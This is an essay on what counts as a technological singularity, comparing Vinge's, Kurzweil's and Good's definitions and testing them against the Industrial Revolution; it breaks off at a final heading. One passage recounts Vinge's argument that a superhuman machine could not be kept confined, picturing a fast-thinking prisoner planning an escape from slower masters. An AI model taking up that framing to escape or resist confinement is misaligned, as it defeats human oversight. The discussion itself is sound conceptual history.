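# What counts as a technological singularity: Vinge's and Kurzweil's definitions, and whether the Industrial Revolution qualifies

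## Where the word came from and what the dispute is about

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history when technology changes life so much that what was true before no longer holds. Most people who use the phrase think the singularity is still to come and that artificial intelligence will cause it. Two Americans popularized the phrase. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied it to the creation of minds greater than human. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, associated it with technological change that keeps speeding up until people merge with their machines.

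Readers often treat Vinge's and Kurzweil's definitions as a single idea, and some writers accept neither. The economist Robin Hanson and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are the best known of those who hold that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity. The disagreement is over what an event must do to count as one, and hardly anyone contests the historical facts.

### What mathematics and physics lend to the word

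In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved, often because its value grows without limit near that point. Kurzweil (2005) illustrates this with y = 1/x in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. When x is 1, y is 1; when x is 0.1, y is 10; when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. y exceeds any given number when x is positive and close enough to zero. But the function has no value at zero, because division by zero is undefined, so y never reaches infinity.

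If x is the number of years left until some date, 1/x is 0.1 ten years before the date, 1 when a year remains, and 365 when a day remains. It grows without limit as the date approaches and has no value on the date itself. Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at fixed intervals, has no such end date. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024 and twenty by about a million, but it is still finite on every later date. Kurzweil's forecasts rest on exponential growth. He also claims to find "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, but that too stays finite on every date. He writes that there is no mathematical discontinuity, only growth so steep that it will look vertical to people of today, so he is using the mathematical singularity as a metaphor for extreme speed.

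The black hole supplies two further images, its centre and its event horizon, which are easy to confuse. When a massive star collapses, the equations of general relativity give a centre of zero volume and infinite density. Physicists commonly read such an infinity as a sign that the theory no longer holds there. The event horizon is a surface some distance from the centre. No light escapes from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within. Nothing infinite happens at the horizon. Kurzweil notes that the forces are finite, though very large, anywhere they could be measured, and a traveller could cross the horizon of a big enough black hole without noticing anything unusual. The horizon limits what outsiders can know, but events inside it could still be orderly.

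Someone who calls a historical event a singularity may therefore mean that growth has no bound, as with 1/x, that the old rules fail, as at the centre of a black hole, or that nobody beforehand can see past it, as with a black hole's horizon. These do not have to occur together. For example, we can't reliably forecast the weather three weeks from now, even though the laws of physics will stay the same.

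### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Writers on the subject trace the word to *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), who was von Neumann's friend. Ulam recalls a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

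Ulam gives the idea one sentence, which doesn't mention thinking machines. He is paraphrasing an undated conversation with von Neumann, so little can be inferred from his exact choice of words. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the theory of complex functions. Near such a point, a function swings so violently that it comes as close as one likes to every value, whereas 1/x grows steadily in size towards infinity as x approaches zero. Both men knew the term, but it is unclear from the sentence whether either meant it technically.

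The sentence also changed when Kurzweil quoted it. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and again in the 2005 book, presents it as von Neumann's own words and replaces the phrase about the mode of human life with an ellipsis, which leaves technology as the only driver. In the book, Kurzweil also credits von Neumann with observing that progress is exponential, but Ulam reports only that it is accelerating. Progress can accelerate without being exponential, just as a car that gains one mile an hour every minute is accelerating although its speed grows linearly.

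The idea that machines might surpass their makers is older than the word "singularity". *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) begins with a magazine editor who worried in 1847 that calculating machines, once perfected, might work out how to fix their own defects. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea the argument it had lacked in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

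Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The process could then repeat, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge (1993) keeps this condition when he quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

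Good's argument is strong in its first step, that a machine better than any human designer can produce a still better one. It is weaker after that, because the gains might shrink. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, even an endless series would add up to only twice the first. Good must also assume that the designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of further improvement.

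Vinge connected the idea of an intelligence explosion with the word "singularity". His opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* is the earliest citation under *Singularity* in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, which also reprints his recollection that he first used the term on a panel in 1982. He calls the piece "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. His complaint was partly professional, because an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, although the property he wanted from the comparison, that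 nobody can see in, belongs to the black hole's horizon.

Vinge's 1993 paper, presented ten years later at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, became the standard statement of the idea. In it he put more emphasis on existing rules breaking down, describing a point at which "our models must be discarded". He also cited Ulam's sentence, but set it aside as a remark about normal progress.

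Kurzweil brought the term to a much larger public. In the 2001 essay he described the Singularity as change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history", and a few paragraphs later he used similar words for what a black hole does to space and time. He disagreed with Vinge, however, about whether one can predict what follows the Singularity. Kurzweil writes that in the 1980s he found it hard to see beyond the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, but that after some twenty years of thinking about it he believed one could say meaningful things about what comes next.

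By then the word covered several claims, and careful reasoning required choosing among them. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) chose Good's, taking the core sense to be an intelligence explosion through machines that design better machines. This sense doesn't require events to speed up or any quantity to approach infinity, so a technological singularity need not resemble a mathematical one.

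### Paradigm shifts and the Industrial Revolution

People who doubt that some event was a singularity often say that it was "only" a paradigm shift. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, made that phrase famous with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "paradigm" to mean the body of theory, model solutions and standards that a scientific community shares and works within. As results that do not fit the paradigm accumulate, the community loses confidence in it and adopts a rival, as astronomers did when they put the sun rather than the earth at the centre. Kuhn held that the two camps in such a change do not fully share problems or standards, so they cannot simply compare their theories on a neutral scale.

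Kurzweil applied the phrase "paradigm shift" to engineering and changed its meaning. In the 2001 essay, a paradigm is a method or approach to solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip to make computers more powerful. It yields exponential growth until the method's potential is exhausted. Engineers then change the basic approach, which is the paradigm shift, and growth continues. His main example is computing, which went from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil plots computing speed per thousand dollars across all of these changes and finds that it kept climbing. A paradigm shift in his sense presupposes a common measure before and after the change, which a shift in Kuhn's sense takes away.

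Kurzweil also uses "paradigm shift" on a far larger scale. He writes that the passage from biological evolution to technology was a paradigm shift, and that the coming combination of biological and nonbiological thinking will be the next. He counts the Singularity itself as a paradigm shift, so a doubter who calls it "only" a paradigm shift does not refute him. In everyday speech, a paradigm shift is any large change in how people do something, such as container shipping or working at home, and the speaker need not have a theory of science or a growth curve in mind.

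The Industrial Revolution, the event in dispute, was a paradigm shift in the everyday sense if anything was. It began in Britain around 1760, and historians commonly date the end of its first phase to around 1840, when industrialisation was well under way in Belgium, parts of France and Germany, and the north-eastern United States. James Watt's steam engine, patented in 1769, did the same work as earlier engines on far less coal, and after he adapted it in the 1780s to turn wheels, mills no longer needed a fast river. Richard Arkwright and his imitators put spinning machines and hundreds of workers under one roof and ran them by the clock. Railways followed. Historians rank these changes so high, often beside the adoption of farming, because they broke so sharply with the past. In earlier societies, most people worked the land, and muscle, wind and water supplied nearly all the motive power.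 Extra output went mostly into feeding a larger population, so ordinary people seldom became richer for long. After industrialisation, output per person kept rising from one generation to the next.

### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about artificial intelligence and its dangers, sorted views of the singularity into three schools. Each school has a core claim and a stronger version that not every adherent would accept.

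| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Named advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; minds beyond them will make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after it is wholly unpredictable | Vinge |
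| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve minds form a feedback loop | The loop runs away rapidly until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky observes that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman machines contradicts two schools. The event-horizon school says nobody can forecast what happens after that arrival, and the intelligence-explosion school denies that the old pace would continue once there are much faster designers.

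Yudkowsky compares the runaway loop to nuclear fission, where the outcome depends on how many further events each event sets off. If each improvement in intelligence leads on average to half a further improvement of similar size, the process dies out after about two improvements in total. If the average is 0.9, it dies out after about ten. If the average is above one, the process keeps growing until something outside stops it. Good assumed, without saying so, that the average is above one, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it in advance.

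The strong event-horizon claim looks like the weakest of the set. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who can't predict its next move can still reasonably expect it to win, so it is possible to know something about the outcome without knowing the steps.

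Claims also fit into the schools more neatly than people do. Danaylov objects that Vinge belongs as much with the intelligence explosion as with the event horizon, and the 1993 paper supports him. In it, Vinge quotes Good at length and expects superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales. Even so, the division explains why people often talk past each other. Someone who counts the Industrial Revolution as a singularity because the pace of change rose has not answered an opponent who asks whether it produced anything smarter than a human.

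Ulam's sentence doesn't help either of them much. According to Ulam, von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology, a changing way of life, and a point past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. A Lancashire hand-loom weaver who watched the power looms arrive could have said the same of his own affairs, and perhaps so could a forager whose grandchildren took up farming. If every upheaval that makes life unrecognisable to those who knew it before is a singularity, there have been several, and the word adds little to "revolution" unless a singularity must have some further feature.

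## Vinge's definition: technology creates a greater intelligence

Vinge's definition also requires a mind greater than the human one. His 1993 paper predicts a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, which he writes will happen because technology creates "entities with greater than human intelligence". For an event to qualify, therefore, a greater-than-human intelligence must appear, and technology must have produced it. This excludes a gifted child and a more intelligent species that evolved without anyone's help.

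### Four routes and a forecast

Vinge lists four ways technology might create a greater intelligence. Engineers could build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large network and its users could "wake up" together as a superhuman mind. People and computers could become so closely connected that each pair can reasonably be considered superhuman. Biologists could improve the human intellect.

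Vinge thought that networks and closer connections between people and computers, which he calls intelligence amplification, were very likely an easier way to create superhuman minds than the AI projects most people imagine. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so adding to one should take less work than making one from nothing. He suggested some modest-sounding projects, such as letting teams of a person and a program enter chess tournaments and building office networks that would make a group of colleagues more effective than its members. He thought the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

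Vinge's list of routes changed over the years, but his definition stayed much the same. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) no longer lists biology as a separate route and adds "Digital Gaia", a world in which nearly every object contains sensors and processors that exchange data. He treats the number of routes as evidence that at least one will succeed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the routes can fail together. Three of the original four need better computer hardware, and Vinge added in a later reprint of the 1993 paper that biology indirectly needs it too.

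Vinge also based his forecast on hardware. Computers had improved at a steady rate for decades, and in 1993 he concluded from that trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated both dates in 2010. By then he was calling the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but not a certainty. If no superhuman mind has appeared by 2031, his forecast will have failed, but people could still use his definition.

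### From natural selection to a runaway

Vinge expects a greater mind to speed up progress, and he argues for this by comparing people with animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. If the climate cools, a species grows thicker fur only because the animals with thin fur die younger, generation after generation. A person can imagine the cold, compare several kinds of coat and sew a good one within days. Because people can test solutions in their heads, Vinge writes, they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A mind that ran these tests much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. It could also build its own successor in less time than people had needed, because designing a better mind is another problem of this kind.

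Vinge adds to Good's intelligence explosion a reason to expect each step to take less time than the last. Suppose each mind is twice as capable as the one before, the first successor takes two years to create, and every later one takes half as long as its predecessor. The times are 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and they add up to less than four years however many steps there are. Capability would then grow faster than exponentially, although Vinge calls the process an "exponential runaway", and would approach infinity at a fixed date, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero.

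In practice, something would prevent the infinity, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory. Vinge's use of the word "singularity" doesn't require one. In notes for a talk at a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) explains that he borrows the word from mathematics for a place where something loses a regular property, which can happen without anything becoming infinite.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from faster thinking to faster progress. A tailor can work out a coat in his head because he already knows how cold and wool behave. Nobody can find out by thought alone whether a new drug is safe, so researchers give it to patients and wait. A mind a thousand times faster would wait just as long, unless it knew enough about the body to simulate the trial. A runaway, if it comes, would therefore probably go fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming,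 where a computer can do the testing. The design of software minds may be one of those fields.

### "The superhumanity is the essence"

Vinge sets von Neumann's singularity aside as normal progress and writes, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he says, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

So for Vinge, acceleration alone does not make a singularity, however steep it becomes. In a 2008 interview, published after his death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge called making or becoming things smarter than humans "the fundamental crux of it". He said that without this, progress probably wouldn't become too fast for people to understand.

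The reason is that human minds are the bottleneck. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) cites what he calls Edelson's Law, according to which the number of important insights that nobody makes grows exponentially. Each new result can combine with all the earlier ones, and people have time to follow up only a small share of the combinations, which leaves society with more knowledge than it can use.

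Vinge describes some developments that other writers might call a singularity as only symptoms that one is near. In the 1993 paper, he expects machines to take over higher and higher levels of work until the old predictions of technological unemployment come true. He also has the impression that radical ideas, which used to take decades to become familiar, now take about eighteen months. These symptoms alone don't meet his definition, because a society could have all of them without containing any intelligence greater than a human's.

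### A golden age and an end of progress

Vinge also describes a future with great wealth and technology but no singularity. He starts from a disagreement about the brain's raw computing power at a workshop in August 1992. Most participants thought computers would match it in ten to forty years, and a minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers might be as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If they were right, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right to argue against thinking machines, Vinge expected hardware to level off early in the 2000s. People would be unable to do the complex design work needed for further improvement, or to automate it.

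Engineers would then have very powerful computers but no way to make better ones, and nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge writes that people would probably see the period as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted a closely similar future in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Vinge points out that Stent himself said the development of transhuman intelligence would overturn his projections.

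By 2005 the levelling off had not come, and Vinge gave more attention to the possibility that software would fail to keep up with hardware. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, offers a half-joking counterpart to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He proposes that the best software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, would add ten such amounts. Exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in its usefulness. In the 2007 talk, he adds that customers would then stop wanting better hardware because nobody could exploit it, and manufacturers would slow down.

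In that talk, Vinge also describes the happiest version of a future without a singularity. World population falls peacefully, everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living, and civilization lasts for tens of thousands of years. He supposes that by the end of that time the species would become something greater than it is, "even without the Singularity". Superhuman beings therefore appear in this future, but he doesn't call it a singularity. He seems to assume that a singularity comes from a burst of technology and not from 20,000 years of gradual change, though he doesn't say how fast the change must be.

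### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge calls a mind weakly superhuman if it surpasses ours only in speed, and strongly superhuman if it surpasses ours by being different in kind. He introduces the terms while arguing with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, who believed that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a weakly superhuman prisoner in a house whose masters think a million times more slowly. For every hour that passes for the masters, the prisoner has about 114 years to plan an escape.

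To show that speed isn't everything, Vinge imagines running a dog's mind very fast. He asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, and evidently thinks not. He adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the magazine version of the paper, keeps the dog example but omits the remark about rewiring.

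Vinge admits that it is hard to say what strongly superhuman minds would be like, but his best guess is that they could exchange far more information per second than people can through speech and writing. They could also copy and merge parts of themselves and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand, so an outsider might not be able to count them.

The dog example weakens Vinge's own case. He argues for a runaway based on running simulations faster, yet he concludes that the new era will differ from ours as we differ from animals. If speed can't turn a dog into a person, it may not turn people into something comparably different. Vinge could reply that dogs do no research, whereas a fast human-like mind could. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of work on designing minds in under nine hours, and might discover the rewiring that a different kind of mind requires.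 Weak superhumanity would then lead to strong superhumanity. The reply is plausible, but it assumes that a human-like mind can find such a design and that the search needs few slow experiments in the outside world.

### Whether it has to be sudden

In his 1993 paper, Vinge claims only that the change will probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, though he often writes as though speed were part of the idea. He says the old rules will disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and wonders what the world will be like a month or two later, or even a day or two later.

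In his 2005 conference talk, Vinge treats the speed of the transition as an open question. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. He cites Kurzweil's 2005 book as an example of the soft kind. Since Vinge counts both kinds of takeoff as ways of passing through the Singularity, his definition can't require suddenness. Historians' disagreement about the Industrial Revolution's dates therefore doesn't disqualify it. Its first phase lasted some eighty years, which is longer than Vinge's "years" suggests, but excluding it would still require a better reason.

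Vinge dreaded a hard takeoff and thought it more plausible than most of his friends did. He suggested that it might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of an arms race. One reason he gave for finding it plausible was the speed of the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the Internet in 2003. In the 2008 interview, he recalled that it reached nearly every vulnerable machine within about twenty minutes. In an essay that Gizmodo quotes, he also pointed to early humans, who he said could bring about change "orders of magnitude faster than other animals could".

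Neither comparison fully supports his figure of 100 hours. The worm copied itself very quickly but did not become more intelligent. Early humans changed their surroundings quickly by evolutionary standards, but their rise took many thousands of years.

### Greater in which abilities?

Vinge's definition doesn't specify in what respect the new mind must be greater. Surpassing people at one ability can't be enough, because calculators had long been better at arithmetic, and Vinge noted in 1993 that chess programs could already beat almost all human players. High test scores can't be enough either. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test then in existence, and he still placed the Singularity in the future.

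Vinge's later wordings are stricter. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the new beings would be smarter than humans "in every way we think of humans being smart and creative", and in his 2007 and 2010 talks he said they would surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. He also told Blaschke that his basic idea hadn't changed significantly since the early 1980s, so it seems fair to apply the stricter wording to the 1993 paper too.

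The word "every" makes the definition very demanding. A machine that outdid the best human scientists and engineers but wrote poor novels would not meet it, though it could well start the runaway that Vinge describes. Weak superhumanity, such as a mind like an average person's running a million times faster, is another awkward case. Such a mind could produce far more than any human being, but perhaps nothing that an average person couldn't produce with enough time. Whether it surpasses people in creativity depends on whether one judges the quantity of its ideas or their kind.

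In the 2005 conference talk, Vinge defined the essential change more loosely as "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". This definition doesn't specify which abilities must improve, but it keeps present-day humans as the standard of comparison. If people enhance themselves, they count as the greater intelligence, and the standard stays the same. Vinge also remarked that humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, which lends some support to the view that markets and governments are superhuman minds.

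Vinge's definition also leaves unclear whether creating such a mind is enough or whether the runaway has to follow. Suppose Drexler were right, and the makers of a superhuman machine kept it confined, used its answers and never let it build a successor. The Singularity would have happened according to Vinge's sentence about superhumanity. But in the passage on the golden age, he refers to "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity", and Drexler's case has no runaway. Vinge thus describes the essence of the Singularity in two different ways in the 1993 paper. He didn't have to choose between them, because he thought confinement would fail and greater minds would go on to create still greater ones.

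Elsewhere Vinge leans towards defining the singularity by the creation of a greater intelligence alone. In *Singular Visionary*, a mid-1990s interview with Kevin Kelly, he described his own version as very narrow, saying that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, they will soon make machines smarter than any human, "And that's it." In 2007 he used the name for the event in which people create, or become, creatures smarter than humans. The most consistent reading is that the greater intelligence defines the singularity, and the runaway is a prediction about what that intelligence will do. Someone could then agree that a singularity had happened and still conclude that Vinge was wrong about its effects.

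### The steam engine against Vinge's definition

The steam engine fails Vinge's definition however these uncertainties are resolved. An engine of 1840 surpassed people and horses in strength and stamina, but not in intelligence. Machines did take over a little of the work of control, but only people could design better engines. Watt fitted his engines with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that kept the speed steady by reducing the supply of steam when the engine ran too fast. Joseph Marie Jacquard's loom of 1804 wove patterns from punched cards.

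The steam age even had feedback loops. Engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more engines. Better machine tools made better parts, which engineers used to build still better tools. But people had to work out each improvement in design, at the speed at which they could think, sketch and argue. In Vinge's terms, the simulator (the human mind) was the same in 1840 as in 1760, although more people were applying it to machinery, with better books and instruments.

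The Industrial Revolution made people slightly more intelligent in a sense that Vinge recognises, but not enough to count as a singularity. He writes that every improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on is, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. Railways carried letters faster, and steam-driven presses printed far more newspapers. But Vinge was writing about the computers and networks of his own day, which were much more powerful aids to thought, and he regarded even those only as steps towards a singularity. An engineer in 1840 who read journals knew more than his grandfather had, but other engineers could still follow his reasoning and compete with him.

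Vinge wrote in the 2010 notes that the Singularity would be qualitatively different from the Industrial Revolution and the development of agriculture because "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". The top players of 1840 were manufacturers, engineers and politicians, and nobody has shown that they were more intelligent than their counterparts of 1760.

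## Why Vinge excludes the printing press and other past inventions

Vinge expected critics to reply that there had been singularities before, such as the printing press. In an *H+ Magazine* interview quoted in Futurismic's *Singularity school with Vernor Vinge*, he said that before Gutenberg, you could have told somebody what a printing press was and what its consequences would be. The listener might not have believed you but would have understood you. Nobody can explain a printing press to a goldfish or a flatworm, and Vinge thought that people today would be in the goldfish's position if someone tried to explain the world after the Singularity to them.

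Vinge liked to illustrate the same point with Mark Twain. In a *Wired* interview reprinted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), he imagines a time machine that brings Twain into the 21st century. He thinks Twain would come up to speed in a day or two and probably have a very good time. Vinge grants that new inventions generally had all sorts of unexpected consequences, but says people could understand them.

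Twain is an easy case. He lived from 1835 to 1910, travelled by train and steamship, had a telephone in his house and lost a fortune on a typesetting machine. An English farmer of 1700, who had never seen a machine driven by anything but muscle, wind or water, would be a fairer test of the Industrial Revolution. The farmer would need much longer than two days, but Vinge's argument still holds, because it depends on whether understanding is possible at all, as it is for the farmer but not for the goldfish.

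In his 2005 conference talk, Vinge compared the Singularity with the printing press, agriculture and fire, and then with the rise of humankind, which he called "perhaps" the closest analogy. He also listed the beginning of life on Earth. In the *H+* interview he was firmer, saying that fire, printing, cities and agriculture are the wrong comparisons and that the rise of multicellular life may be another right one. Agriculture changed how people lived, but farmers had the same kind of brain as foragers. When humans appeared, the other animals had to live with a species whose plans they could not understand. This is why Vinge makes superhumanity the essence of the Singularity and treats even very large inventions as ordinary progress.

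### Unpredicted, unbelievable and incomprehensible

People call a change "unimaginable" when nobody predicted it, when nobody would have believed it, or when nobody could have understood it. Vinge's argument works only if we distinguish these three meanings.

Nobody predicted Alexander Fleming's 1928 discovery of a mould that killed bacteria, but any doctor of the time could have understood and believed a report of it. People can also understand a claim without believing it. The philosopher John Locke tells a story about a king of Siam who heard from the Dutch ambassador that water in Holland sometimes grew hard enough to bear an elephant. The king understood this well enough to reject it, and replied that he was now sure the ambassador was lying. Rejecting a claim requires understanding it, so a goldfish can't reject a claim about printing.

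Only the last kind of change counts as a singularity for Vinge. He would agree that nobody predicted the Industrial Revolution, but that isn't enough to make it a singularity under his definition.

### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

The best economists of the period did not foresee the growth that the Industrial Revolution would bring. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial engines started work. Smith expected growth to come from the division of labour, larger markets and saving, but he also thought each country's soil, climate and position among other countries set a limit to its wealth. He thought wages and profits would probably both be very low in a country that reached this limit.

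In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus gave a reason to expect poverty. He argued that, unchecked, population would double every 25 years, while food production could at best rise by a fixed amount in each such period. If both started at 1, then after 200 years, or eight periods, population would be 256 and food 9. Hunger, disease or later marriage would keep population from getting that far ahead, and a larger population would soon use up any gain in output.

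In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo explained how he expected economic growth to stop. As population rises, farmers have to cultivate poorer land, where each extra worker adds less grain. Wages can't fall for long below what workers need to feed themselves, and owners of the better land can charge higher rents. Profits therefore shrink until people have too little reason to invest. Ricardo knew that better machinery and farming would interrupt this decline, but he expected them only to delay the end of growth.

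The economic historian E. A. Wrigley argued in *Continuity, Chance and Change* (1988) that these were sensible conclusions about the economy the three men knew. In this "organic economy", as Wrigley calls it, almost everything came from the land, including food, fodder for horses, wool, leather and wood for fuel, and the supply of land was fixed. Coal relaxed the limit because it holds the energy of plants that grew millions of years ago, so a country that burns it can use far more heat and power than its own fields and forests supply each year. By Wrigley's later estimate, replacing the coal that England and Wales used in 1850 would have taken more woodland than their whole land area. Great Britain's population rose from about 10.5 million in 1801 to about 37 million in 1901, and the average person was better fed in 1901 than in 1801.

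So the Industrial Revolution was largely unpredicted, but by 1830 the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay could extend a trend that Smith had been too early to see. In an essay for the *Edinburgh Review* that year, he imagined the Britain of 1930 with fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his day, and with machines in every house that worked on principles nobody had yet discovered. About 49 million people were living in Britain and Ireland in the early 1930s.

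Macaulay also wrote that many people would think such a prophecy insane. In 1825, a writer in the *Quarterly Review* had ridiculed the idea that locomotives might travel twice as fast as stagecoaches, saying that people would as soon let themselves be fired off on a rocket. He understood exactly what he was rejecting, but he was wrong about the speed. Four years later, Stephenson's *Rocket* reached nearly thirty miles an hour.

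It seems clear that these observers could have followed an explanation. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith describes a boy employed to open and shut a steam engine's valve, who tied a string to it so that the engine did the work instead. A visitor from 1900 could have told Smith that engines would get much better, that coal would free industry from the limits of woodland and water power, and that railways and steamships would bring cheap grain from other continents. Smith lacked the physics of energy, which dates from the 1840s, but he could have learned it in a few weeks. Ricardo could have found the exact step in his own reasoning that failed. Any objections they raised would have been relevant.

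Following the account is not the same as grasping what life in a factory town would be like, but people learned that by living there. George Stephenson, who built the *Rocket* with his son Robert, was a colliery worker's son who couldn't read until he was eighteen. Farm labourers became mechanics and engine drivers within a few years. The industrial world was not beyond the minds of people born before it, because they built and ran it.

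In Vinge's test, the explainer already knows how things turned out, which makes past inventions easier to explain. This is fair, because Vinge is asking what the listener's mind is capable of understanding. But the test can't be run on the Singularity, because nobody can bring back a visitor from after it to see whether we understand the explanation. Vinge can only argue by analogy that we wouldn't, and his critics concentrated on that analogy.

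### Does a singularity have to be unpredictable?

Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) collects the most useful criticism of the idea. Hanson had found that conversations about the singularity covered too many topics to examine any of them closely, so he invited 34 people to comment only on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. An open debate on the Extropians email list followed for two weeks in September.

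One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that "the singularity" could mean at least three things, and that Vinge seemed to believe all of them without making clear which were part of the definition. Bostrom called them verticality (progress so fast that its graph looks vertical), superintelligence (the creation of minds greater than human) and unpredictability (the impossibility of knowing what comes afterwards). He asked whether, if the first two came true but people could still predict a good deal, there would have been no singularity, or there would have been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He thought the question was about words but worth settling so that people didn't misunderstand each other.

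Bostrom preferred to leave unpredictability out of the definition. Calling the later world unpredictable means that nobody can know much about it, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody does at present. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since no present action would have foreseeable effects. Bostrom also thought some predictions were reasonable. He expected superintelligent beings to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several of them competed, he expected that we could predict part of their behaviour with economic reasoning. And since people would create the first ones, he thought we might learn a lot about the later world from their makers' values.

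The last prediction is less certain than the others. Bostrom admits that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values nobody intended, and even makers who hold the values they want their machine to have may not know how to instil them. But his general point doesn't depend on this prediction, because the future beyond the singularity isn't wholly unpredictable if even one useful prediction is possible.

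Bostrom also distinguished predicting something from understanding it. Someone might correctly predict that future minds will enjoy pleasures far beyond any human experience without knowing what those pleasures feel like. He accepted that people could be like goldfish in that sense. Vinge could therefore give up the claim of unpredictability and still exclude the printing press, because that argument depends on what people can understand.

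In his published replies, Vinge moved much closer to Bostrom's position. He called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He reduced his own position to the claims that superhuman intelligence may plausibly appear if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

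However, "less understandable" is a much weaker claim than the goldfish comparison. The Industrial Revolution was arguably less understandable than the changes before it, given how badly Smith and Ricardo misjudged it. If incomprehension comes in degrees, it doesn't sharply separate past inventions from the Singularity. Vinge needs the requirement of a greater mind to make that distinction, and comprehension becomes a reason to think the distinction matters.

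Bostrom and Vinge drew the line in the same place for nanotechnology, by which Bostrom meant machinery that could build almost anything molecule by molecule. Bostrom thought it would soon lead to superintelligence. If it did not, he thought progress would be very fast by today's standards, but there would be no singularity, because complex machines and medical instruments would still be extremely hard to design. Vinge agreed, and expected progress as a whole to level off, as in Gunther Stent's golden age.

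Nanotechnology would be a more extreme version of the Industrial Revolution, and both leave the design work to people. If nanotechnology wouldn't qualify as a singularity without a greater mind to use it, even though it could build nearly anything, then the cotton-spinning machines of the Industrial Revolution don't qualify either.

### Goldfish, insects and people who keep up

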